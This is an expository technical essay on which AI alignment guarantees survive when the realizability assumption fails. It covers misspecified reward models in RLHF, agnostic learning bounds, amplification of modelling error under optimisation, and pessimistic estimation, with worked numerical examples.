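# Which alignment guarantees survive when the realizability assumption fails

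## What does the realizability assumption say, and what counts as surviving without it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, and part of it is mathematical. A typical result is a proof that a training method, such as learning from people's choices between pairs of answers, will produce a system that scores well by the person's true objective, given certain assumptions about the person and the learner. Nearly all of these proofs give the learner a *hypothesis class*, which is the set of reward functions, policies or world models that it can represent. Most also assume that the truth is in that set, an assumption learning theorists call *realizability*.

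The term "realizability" comes from supervised learning, where a program learns to label things from labelled examples. In the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use the example of a learner that predicts whether a papaya will taste good from its colour and hardness. Its candidate rules are rectangles in the colour–hardness plane, and the problem is *realizable* if some rectangle classifies every papaya correctly. They then ask whether anyone can guarantee that such a rectangle exists. The equivalent question about human objectives is harder to answer.

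A problem is *misspecified* when the truth lies outside the class, or when the assumed link between the objective and the feedback is wrong. A guarantee is *agnostic* when it compares the learner with the best member of the class without assuming that the class contains the truth.

### The objects in the theorems

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the *Markov decision process*. In the form that Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, uses, it consists of states $x$, actions $a$, a rule $P(x' \mid x, a)$ for the probability of each next state, a *reward function* $r(x,a)$ that scores each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid x)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average:

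$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(x_h, a_h)\Big].$$

For a chatbot, the horizon is often one step. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response $y$, and the episode ends there. Theorists call this a contextual bandit.

Nobody can write down the reward function for a good answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developers estimate one from comparisons. To do that they need a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces their choices. The standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

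$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $y \succ y'$ means that the person picks $y$ over $y'$. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being picked. An advantage of one unit raises that chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. Only differences in reward affect these chances, so rewards of (2, 3, 1) for three responses describe the same choices as (1, 2, 0). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents the formula as a case of random utility, in which the person perceives each response's reward plus noise from a bell-like distribution (the Gumbel) and picks the response with the larger sum.

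With a reward in hand, the second stage of RLHF trains the policy to score highly without moving too far from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures how badly $q$ approximates $p$. It is zero only when the two agree, and it generally changes if they swap places. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference policy. This objective has an exact solution, the *Gibbs policy*:

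$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In words: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and renormalise. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$ the Gibbs policy picks the better one 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.99% of the time. A response with reference probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

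The Gibbs formula does not depend on realizability. It holds for any reward function, including one that the learner cannot represent, as Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. So the ideal policy $\pi_{r^*}$ stays well defined as a benchmark even when the learner cannot find it. *Regret* is the value lost compared with a stated benchmark policy, measured by the true objective. Here it is $J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\hat\pi)$ for a trained policy $\hat\pi$, where $J$ is computed with $r^*$. The Gibbs formula does require a free choice among all possible policies, which a neural network with a limited number of parameters does not offer.

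### What can lie outside the class

"The truth is in the class" can refer to at least four different truths.

The first candidate is the reward function. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the reward model can express, realizability means $r^* \in \mathcal{R}$. It fails when, for example, the model scores responses by a weighted sum of features while the person cares about how the features interact. Hong and colleagues measure the failure by

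$$\zeta = \inf_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\; \sup_{x,a}\; \big|R(x,a) - R^*(x,a)\big|,$$

which is the largest error of the best available candidate over all inputs and outputs.

The behavioural model can be wrong even if $\mathcal{R}$ contains every possible reward function. People may choose by a rule other than Bradley–Terry, perhaps because they get tired or favour whichever answer comes first. The learner then uses the wrong rule to infer rewards from their choices, and enlarging $\mathcal{R}$ does not help.

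A policy class $\Pi$ can also be realizable, which means that it contains an optimal policy. Li observes that this is a weaker requirement than having a class of world models that includes the true one. Taking the best policy for each model in such a class gives a set of policies that is no larger and includes an optimal one. The conversion does not work in reverse, because a simple policy can be optimal in a world far too complicated to model. Theorems that use value functions (predictions of future reward) often require a stronger condition than realizability, called *Bellman completeness*, which means that computing today's values from any candidate for tomorrow's must give another member of the class. Adding one function to a complete class can break completeness, as Li notes, but it can never break realizability.

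Finally, the realizability assumption can apply to the world model or prior. A Bayesian learner assigns initial probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world, or about what its user wants, and updates them on evidence. If the true hypothesis starts with probability zero, no evidence can raise that probability.

In other cases, there is no single true objective to represent. RLHF typically pools comparisons from many annotators and fits one score to the pool. If the annotators want different things, the question of whether $r^*$ is in the class has no answer until someone specifies how $r^*$ should combine their preferences.

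A theorem can drop one of these assumptions and keep all the rest. Hong and colleagues allow a reward outside the class, but their learner observes numerical rewards with unbiased noise, so there is no behavioural model to misspecify. Their main guarantees also require the algorithm to know the size of the error in advance. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It restricts the policies, but assumes that every comparison follows Bradley–Terry exactly and that data are unlimited. Both papers are about "misspecification", but you can infer very little about one paper's setting from a result in the other.

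### What more data can remove

Supervised learning has a clean answer to the loss of realizability. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, use the word "agnostic" for learning with virtually no assumptions about the target. Write $L(h)$ for the probability that a rule $h$ mislabels a fresh example. An agnostic learner returns a rule $\hat h$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

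$$L(\hat h) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} L(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The *approximation error* is the distance from the truth to the best member of the class $\mathcal{H}$. The *estimation error* comes from picking a member using a finite sample. For a finite class, Shalev-Shwartz's lecture slides *General Learning Model and Bias-Complexity tradeoff* prove that $\lceil 2\log(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2 \rceil$ examples are enough.

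Some made-up numbers show how the two terms behave. A learner has to predict which of two answers a person will choose. The person always chooses the factually correct one. The learner has 1,000 candidate rules, all of which look only at length and formatting, and the best of them is wrong 8% of the time. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound gives:

| Comparisons collected | Approximation error | Estimation error, at most | Total, at most |
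|---|---|---|---|
| 2,120 | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| 211,933 | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| 21,193,270 | 8% | 0.1% | 8.1% |

Ten thousand times as much data removes nearly all of the second term and none of the first. Only a different class can lower the 8%, for instance one with rules that check facts. (If the person were also inconsistent, part of the first column would be noise that no rule could predict, so in practice the floor mixes the two.)

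Dropping realizability also increases the amount of data required. If one of the 1,000 rules had been perfect, 991 comparisons would have been enough to reach 1% error under the textbook's bound for the realizable case, $\log(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)/\varepsilon$, instead of 211,933. That 1% would also have been an absolute error rate. The agnostic guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class, so a learner can satisfy it by coming close to the best of 1,000 bad rules. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say, the strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of class.

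For agents that act over many steps the price can be much worse. The matching goal in Li's thesis is a policy with $V^{\hat\pi} \ge \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^\pi - \varepsilon$. In the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\; |\Pi|,\; |\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of states. The supervised bound grows with the *logarithm* of the number of candidates. This one can grow with the number itself, or exponentially in the horizon: two actions and fifty steps already give $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. Further structure in the problem can bring the figure down, but that structure is again an assumption.

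### Where fitting settles when the truth is missing

The agnostic bound applies to learners that minimise the error we care about. Reward models and Bayesian assistants instead fit probabilities to observed feedback. What happens to them when no candidate is correct?

Take maximum likelihood first, the method of choosing the candidate that gives the observed data the highest probability. Suppose the data come from a distribution $g$ and the candidates are $f_\theta$. With enough data the average log-likelihood of a candidate approaches its expectation, which Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, splits in two:

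$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log f_\theta(X)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(X)] - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f_\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so maximising likelihood amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the truth. If one candidate is uniquely closest, the estimate converges to it under mild conditions. The econometrician Halbert White gave the general treatment in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), and warned that this limit may differ from the truth on the quantity one wanted to know. Statisticians call the limit the *pseudo-true parameter*, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes as "the actual target of the fitting procedure".

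This covers the usual way of training a reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that fitting Bradley–Terry scores with the standard logistic loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of people's choices.

Bayesian updating gives much the same result. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, 50% and 80%. The KL divergence from the truth is about 0.020 for the first and 0.105 for the second, so each toss shifts the log odds towards 50% by 0.085 on average. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, a learner that started with even odds now favours 50% by about 4,700 to 1. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds exceed $10^{36}$ to 1, so the learner is practically certain of a false hypothesis.

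*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, belief ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, which for independent observations are those closest to the truth in KL divergence. If the set has several members, belief may never settle. For example, suppose a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Heads and tails shift the odds by equal factors in opposite directions, so belief keeps wandering between the two hypotheses forever. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the convergence result to very large classes of hypotheses. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual condition on the prior is not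 enough to guarantee convergence in such classes.

Which function is "nearest" also depends on the data collected. In a realizable problem this hardly matters in the long run, because the true function is the best fit under any mix of inputs that covers the relevant cases. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) points out that in misspecified regression, the best fit on the training inputs can differ from the best fit on the test inputs.

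An example from Gopalan and colleagues shows how much the learned reward can depend on which responses are compared. A person's true rewards for three responses are (1, 2, 0) throughout, so the second response is the best. The learner, to a close approximation, can only represent rewards of the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$. Every choice follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and data are unlimited. If all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the best fit is $\alpha = 1$, which ranks the best response last. If they are all between the first and second, the best fit is $\alpha = -0.5$, which ranks it first. Comparing only the second and third gives $\alpha = -2$, and an equal mixture of the three comparisons gives about $-0.43$.

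### Graceful, amplified, collapsing

Most of the important bounds on how much a learner loses when its hypothesis class misses the truth by a small amount $\varepsilon$ follow one of three patterns.

A guarantee is *graceful* if the loss is at most $c\,\varepsilon$ plus an estimation error that more data can remove, where $c$ is a fixed number. The agnostic bound for supervised learning is graceful with $c = 1$.

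It is *amplified* if the loss is at most $K\varepsilon$, where $K$ grows with the dimension of the problem, the horizon, or how far the trained policy strays from the data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, coined the phrase "misspecification amplification" for one case. They use least squares to fit a function from a given class on one distribution of inputs, then test it on another in which some inputs are up to $C$ times as common. Even with infinite data, the squared error on the test inputs can come arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$, although the class contains a function whose squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$. With $C = 100$, a typical error of $\varepsilon$ can grow to almost $10\varepsilon$. An amplified bound can easily be vacuous. If rewards run from 0 to 1,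 then $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 200$ give a bound of 2, which is more than the largest possible loss. Still, the loss is small if the model is accurate enough.

A guarantee is *collapsing* if, however small $\varepsilon > 0$ is, there are cases in which the loss exceeds some fixed amount. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) contains a simple statistical example. Data follow a bell curve centred on zero, except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ that sits around a remote value $a$. The bell curve nearest in KL divergence is centred on $\varepsilon a$. If one observation in a million is around a billion, the centre is at 1,000, far from almost all of the data. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ does not help if $a$ can grow faster than $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Under the Hellinger distance, another measure of closeness, the centre of the nearest curve returns to zero as $\varepsilon$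 goes to zero.

As that example suggests, a verdict of this kind depends on both the theorem and how $\varepsilon$ is measured. *Pointwise error* is the largest error over all inputs and outputs, like Hong and colleagues' $\zeta$. *Average error* weights each error by how often the input and output occur in the data. Suppose a reward model is right on 999 of 1,000 equally common responses and scores the last one 10 units too high. Its average error is 0.01 and its pointwise error is 10. A guarantee can be graceful when $\varepsilon$ is the pointwise error but collapse when $\varepsilon$ is the average error.

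## Why can a small modelling error become a large loss once it is optimised?

A policy trained against a reward model chooses the outputs that the model scores, whereas a supervised learner does not choose its inputs. Training pushes the policy towards the outputs with the highest scores, including any that the reward model overrates. The reward model's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the results of optimising against it. Two short derivations bound the resulting loss.

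### Two bounds

Write $r(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under a reward function $r$. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, and suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every prompt and response. Out of some set of policies, let $\pi^*$ be the one that maximises $r^*$ and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximises $\hat r$. Then

$$r^*(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat r(\pi^*) + \varepsilon \;\le\; \hat r(\hat\pi) + \varepsilon \;\le\; r^*(\hat\pi) + 2\varepsilon.$$

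The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under $\hat r$. Optimising the learned reward therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The factor of two is needed. If two responses are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the model can score both at 0.5, and the optimiser may pick the worse one, losing $0.2 = 2\varepsilon$. The bound does not depend on how hard the optimiser searches or on the size of the policy set. The argument also holds with a KL penalty, because the same penalty appears on both sides and cancels.

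Now suppose that the error is at most $\varepsilon$ only on average, over the distribution $\mu$ that the training responses came from. The *coverage coefficient* of a policy is the largest ratio between the probability it gives a response and the probability the data gave it:

$$C_\pi = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

Reweighting the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|\hat r - r^*| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,|\hat r - r^*|\Big] \;\le\; C_\pi\,\varepsilon,$$

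and the chain of inequalities goes through as before with larger errors:

$$r^*(\pi^*) - r^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is instead the root-mean-square error, which is closer to what regression controls, each $C$ becomes $\sqrt{C}$. $C_{\pi^*}$ depends on whether the data included the best responses, while $C_{\hat\pi}$ depends on which policy the optimiser reaches. For problems with many steps, the corresponding quantity is *concentrability*, which Li defines as the largest ratio, over all policies in the class and all steps, of how often a policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data.

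Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is exact except on 0.1% of the responses in the data, which are worthless but get a score of 1. Its average error is 0.001, and a test on 500 fresh responses has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad ones. If the best of the other responses is worth 0.9, the optimiser loses 0.9 by putting all its probability on the worthless ones. This makes them 1,000 times as likely as they were in the data, so $C_{\hat\pi}\,\varepsilon = 1$, and the bound is nearly tight.

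If the flaw affects one response in a million, the average error falls to 0.000001, but the loss is still 0.9. In the terms of the previous section, the guarantee is graceful when error is measured pointwise. When error is measured on average, the guarantee is amplified if the coverage coefficient is bounded and collapsing if it is unbounded.

Weaker optimisation does less harm. Suppose a system draws $n$ responses from $\mu$ and returns the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was under $\mu$, so the coverage coefficient is at most $n$. If the flaw affects 0.1% of responses, the chance of returning a worthless one is 1% at $n = 10$, 10% at $n = 100$, 63% at $n = 1{,}000$ and over 99% at $n = 5{,}000$.

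### Having a good candidate and finding it

The $2\varepsilon$ bound applies to a learner that already has a reward function within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Most theorems about misspecification assume only that the class contains such a function, and fitting may not find it.

This causes the misspecification amplification described earlier, which Amortila and colleagues produce with a class of just two functions. As a numerical illustration of their construction, suppose the first function is off by 0.05 everywhere, while the second is exact on 99% of inputs and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the other 1%. The first has a mean squared error of 0.0025 and the second slightly less, so least squares selects the second, however much data it gets. If a new distribution contains only inputs from that 1%, the mean squared error is almost 0.25, nearly 100 times the first function's.

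They also give a method that avoids this, *disagreement-based regression*. It compares candidates in pairs, and only on inputs where the two differ by at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\,\max_{g}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\,\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

Each candidate $f$ gets the score of its worst comparison, and the candidate with the best such score wins. With $\tau = 3\varepsilon = 0.15$, the two functions in the example count as agreeing on 99% of inputs. This removes the region where the second function had gained its advantage. On the remaining 1% it clearly loses. The squared error on the new distribution is then at most

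$$17\,\varepsilon^2 + O\!\left(\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Coverage now multiplies only the estimation error, which more data can remove. In root-mean-square terms, what is left is about $4\varepsilon$.

So amplification is partly a fault of the fitting method. I would not read too much into this for reward models, though.

The minimisation does not appear computationally tractable, and the labels $y_i$ are noisy measurements of the target, not choices between pairs. The proof also assumes that some candidate is close to the truth everywhere. If the best candidate is close only on average, no method that must return a member of the class can avoid amplification, because the class might contain only the second function.

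### When the learner chooses what to try

A learner that can run its own experiments might hope to do better than one with a fixed dataset. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that it can do very badly. Their learner gets a list of $d$ numerical features for each state and action. For every policy, some weighted sum of the features predicts the policy's future reward to within $\delta$, everywhere. Yet there are environments with two actions per step in which any algorithm that reliably gets within 1/2 of the best possible value (on a scale from 0 to 1) needs a number of episodes on the order of

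$$\min\{|\mathcal{S}|,\; 2^H,\; e^{d\delta^2/16}\},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $H$ the horizon. For the cost to be exponential in the horizon, $\delta$ has to be of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. Taking the constants at face value, 50 steps and 55,000 features give about $10^{15}$ episodes at $\delta = 0.1$.

The hard environment is a binary tree in which one leaf has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The learner can find that leaf only by trying leaves one at a time. The features are random vectors of length one, which are almost at right angles to each other in high dimensions. If the weights equal the feature vector of the rewarded leaf, the weighted sum is 1 at that leaf and within $\delta$ of zero at all the others. So whichever leaf has the reward, some linear function predicts the rewards to within $\delta$. But the features were drawn without reference to the reward,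 so they don't help the learner find it. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows everything about the tree except the reward. It also holds for any richer class that includes the linear functions, such as neural networks.

Does a small error ever help, then? Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied the following month that it does, if it is small relative to the number of features. They simplified the problem to a single choice from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of actions, one of which pays. The construction with random features requires

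$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d} \;\ge\; \sqrt{8\ln|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If instead $\varepsilon\sqrt{d} \le 1/100$, a learner can get within 1/4 of the best reward in at most $3d\log(1 + 1/(d\varepsilon^2))$ trials. With 10,000 features and an error of 0.0001, that is about 276,000 trials, regardless of the number of actions. The proposed explanation is that a moderate error can be reached with enough meaningless features, but a very small error with few features is possible only if the features carry information about the reward.

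Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, worked out the trade-off in more detail. For a learner that wants to lose less than $\delta$, there are features that force it to try at least $\frac12 \exp\!\big(\frac{d-1}{8}(\varepsilon/\delta)^2\big)$ actions on average. For any features at all, about $4d\log\log d + 16$ trials are enough if $\delta > 2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$. With 1,001 features, the formulas give:

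| Loss the learner will accept | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| $2\varepsilon$ | At least $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ in the worst case |
| $5\varepsilon$ | At least 74 in the worst case |
| $10\varepsilon$ | The lower bound is below 2, so it has no force |
| Just over $91\varepsilon$ | At most about 7,750 |

The upper bound uses the $2\varepsilon$ argument from the start of this section. The learner tries a well-spread set of actions and fits a weighted sum of the features by least squares. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem on experimental design guarantees that some choice of actions keeps the error of the fit below $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ on *every* action. The action with the highest fitted value is then worse than the best action by at most twice that bound. The loss from a misspecified linear model is thus larger than the modelling error by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the guarantee counts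 as amplified.

In supervised learning, the dimension $d$ does not multiply the modelling error $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random examples, the average squared error of the same kind of fit is of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$, and more data shrinks the $d/n$ term. Lattimore and colleagues point out that this differs from optimisation because the test input comes from the same distribution as the examples. An optimiser chooses the action with the highest prediction, where the error may be far above average.

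There is one known way to avoid the $\sqrt{d}$ factor, which is to assume that few of the features matter. Lattimore and colleagues were "only modestly optimistic" that this would help, but *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) showed that it does. As Du, Yang and Wang (2025) summarise the result in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, a polynomial number of samples is enough for a loss of order $\varepsilon$ if the number of relevant features is a fixed constant.

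### Living with an error of unknown size

A deployed system often has to earn reward while it learns. Over $T$ rounds, the best achievable regret for a $d$-dimensional linear model with error $\varepsilon$ is of order $d\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$. As $T$ grows, the first term's contribution per round goes to zero, but the second term's stays at $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

Earlier algorithms for changing contexts had to be given $\varepsilon$ in advance to set how cautiously they explored, but measuring this error seems to require the true reward. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2020) removed the need for $\varepsilon$. Its method runs about $\log T$ copies of one algorithm, each tuned to a different error level, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. The regret matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

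Foster and colleagues also use a milder measure of error. They take the largest error over the available actions in each round, then the root-mean-square average over rounds. For a chatbot, this means the worst case over responses but an average over prompts, which makes sense because the optimiser picks the response but not the prompt. Averaging also matters in practice because the largest error over all inputs can be arbitrarily large even in fairly benign examples, as *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) notes. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gets similar guarantees more simply, with an algorithm that returns to a known safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret.

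Acting over many steps makes the multiplier larger. Lattimore and colleagues consider an agent that discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$ and can try any state and action in a simulator. Their bound on its loss is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and they believe the dependence on $\gamma$ cannot be improved. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 features, the multiplier is about 316,000. Total reward is at most 100, so the bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003, even before counting the constant.

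Better data can remove part of this amplification. Amortila and colleagues put their regression method inside a standard algorithm for learning from a fixed dataset, which reduced the loss from misspecification to order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, removing the usual factor of $\sqrt{C}$. This requires data that cover every state and action the candidate policies reach. If the data cover only the features, in the sense that errors of the fitted function on the data predict its errors elsewhere, amplification is unavoidable. The tree shows how the two conditions differ. A modest number of leaves can span all the directions in feature space, but a dataset of those leaves will almost certainly miss the one with the reward.

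### Competing only with the policies in the class

All the bounds above compare the learner with the true optimum, so they need some limit on how wrong the class is. *Agnostic policy learning* needs no such limit because it compares the learner only with the best policy in its class $\Pi$. It also assumes nothing about rewards, values or how the environment works.

The agnostic learner does, however, observe true rewards as it acts. In RLHF the rewards come from a learned model, so an agnostic guarantee applies to the learned reward. The first derivation still converts this into a guarantee about the true reward, because it works for any set of policies. If the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, the policy loses at most an extra $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best member of $\Pi$. If the reward is accurate only on average, the bound again depends on the coverage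 coefficient.

Assuming that $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy does not remove the exponential worst-case cost given in the previous section. Du and colleagues prove an exponential lower bound for cases where a linear rule picks the best action in every state, with a clear margin. What matters more is the structure of $\Pi$. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, measure it by the *spanning capacity*:

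$$\mathfrak{C}(\Pi) = \max_{h}\,\max_{M}\;\big|\{(s,a) : \text{some } \pi\in\Pi \text{ reaches } (s,a) \text{ at step } h \text{ of } M\}\big|,$$

where $M$ ranges over all environments without randomness. Li describes it as the size of the largest haystack in which someone could hide a reward from a learner that uses only policies in $\Pi$.

If $\Pi$ contains every policy and there are enough states, the spanning capacity is $A^H$, where $A$ is the number of actions, but for other classes it can be tiny. Suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 in all the others. Even with billions of states and as many policies, the spanning capacity over 50 steps is only 51, because each policy takes action 1 at most once along any path. The learner can run 50 test policies, each of which takes action 1 at a single step whatever the state, and reuse the results to estimate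 the value of every policy in $\Pi$ without testing each one individually.

For a chatbot that answers in one step, the spanning capacity is the number of different responses that policies in $\Pi$ can give to a single prompt. That number is usually enormous, so agnostic learning alone is of little help. A useful guarantee also requires an assumption about how the reward of one response is related to the reward of another.

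The *coverability* of an environment is the smallest value that the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in $\Pi$ can take across all data distributions. Li proves that the spanning capacity equals the coverability of the worst environment.

Whether a small spanning capacity is enough depends on how the learner gathers experience. With a simulator that it can query at any state and action, Jia and colleagues show that the capacity is both necessary and sufficient, up to factors polynomial in the horizon and logarithmic in $|\Pi|$. If the learner has to start each episode from the beginning, they construct a class with bounded capacity that still needs more than polynomially many samples. Their algorithm POPLER succeeds if the class also has a "sunflower" structure. Roughly, this means that a few core policies reproduce most of what the others do, as the 50 test policies do in the example.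 Li's thesis extends the comparison to other kinds of access:

| Access to the environment | Assumption about $\Pi$ | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, any state and action | None | Governed by spanning capacity |
| Episodes from the start | Small spanning capacity | Can be superpolynomial |
| Episodes from the start | Small spanning capacity and sunflower structure | Polynomial |
| Can ask for an expert's value of any action | Expert is in $\Pi$ | Polynomial, without spanning capacity |
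| Can ask for an expert's value of any action | Expert is not in $\Pi$ | At least linear in spanning capacity, in the worst case |
| Restarts from a distribution with good coverage | Policy completeness, which is stronger than realizability | Polynomial in the coverage coefficient |
| Restarts from a distribution with good coverage | None | Not polynomial in general |

The rows about experts are the most relevant to alignment, where the feedback often comes from someone more capable than the learner. An expert's advice can remove the cost of exploration, but only if the learner could in principle act as the expert does. (Errors that build up over the horizon in imitation are a separate problem.)

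Agnostic learners also cannot take full advantage of easy environments. Li constructs a case in which the coverability is a small constant, but any algorithm given only $\Pi$ needs exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. Methods that learn value functions can exploit low coverability, but their guarantees assume that the true value function is in the class. Li does show that a learner with both a simulator and restarts with good coverage can learn efficiently without a class of value functions in environments where a small number of hidden states generate all the observations.

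## What do RLHF guarantees become when reward error is bounded everywhere?

The standard guarantee for RLHF on a fixed set of comparisons assumes a reward of exactly the right form. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take the true reward to be a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r^*(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle$. In a language model, $\phi$ is usually the pretrained network without its last layer. People choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, and the learner fits the weights to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and provided the comparisons span the feature space,

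$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ shrinks as the range of possible rewards grows (it is about 1/150 if rewards range from -5 to 5). The matrix $\Sigma$ is built from the feature differences in the comparisons, so the norm on the left weights errors more heavily in directions that were common in the data.

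A policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can still do badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which it loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n > 1$. The reward is realizable there, so misspecification is not to blame. A response that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a high score by luck, and the optimiser picks it. Their remedy is *pessimism*. The learner keeps the set $\Theta$ of all weights that satisfy the bound above, gives each policy the lowest value that any member of $\Theta$ assigns to it, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. The loss is then at most

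$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\cdot\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\big)\Big\|_2,$$

where $v$ is any fixed vector. (Subtracting $v$ from all the features changes no ranking.) The second factor measures how well the data cover the responses of the best policy $\pi^*$. There is no such factor for the policy that the learner ends up with, whereas the bound for plain optimisation in the previous section needed both.

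The proof depends on $\theta^*$ being in $\Theta$. If the true reward is not linear in the features, there is no $\theta^*$. The confidence set still shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but around the pseudo-true parameter, which gives a wrong reward. A policy's lowest value over the set is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on its true value.

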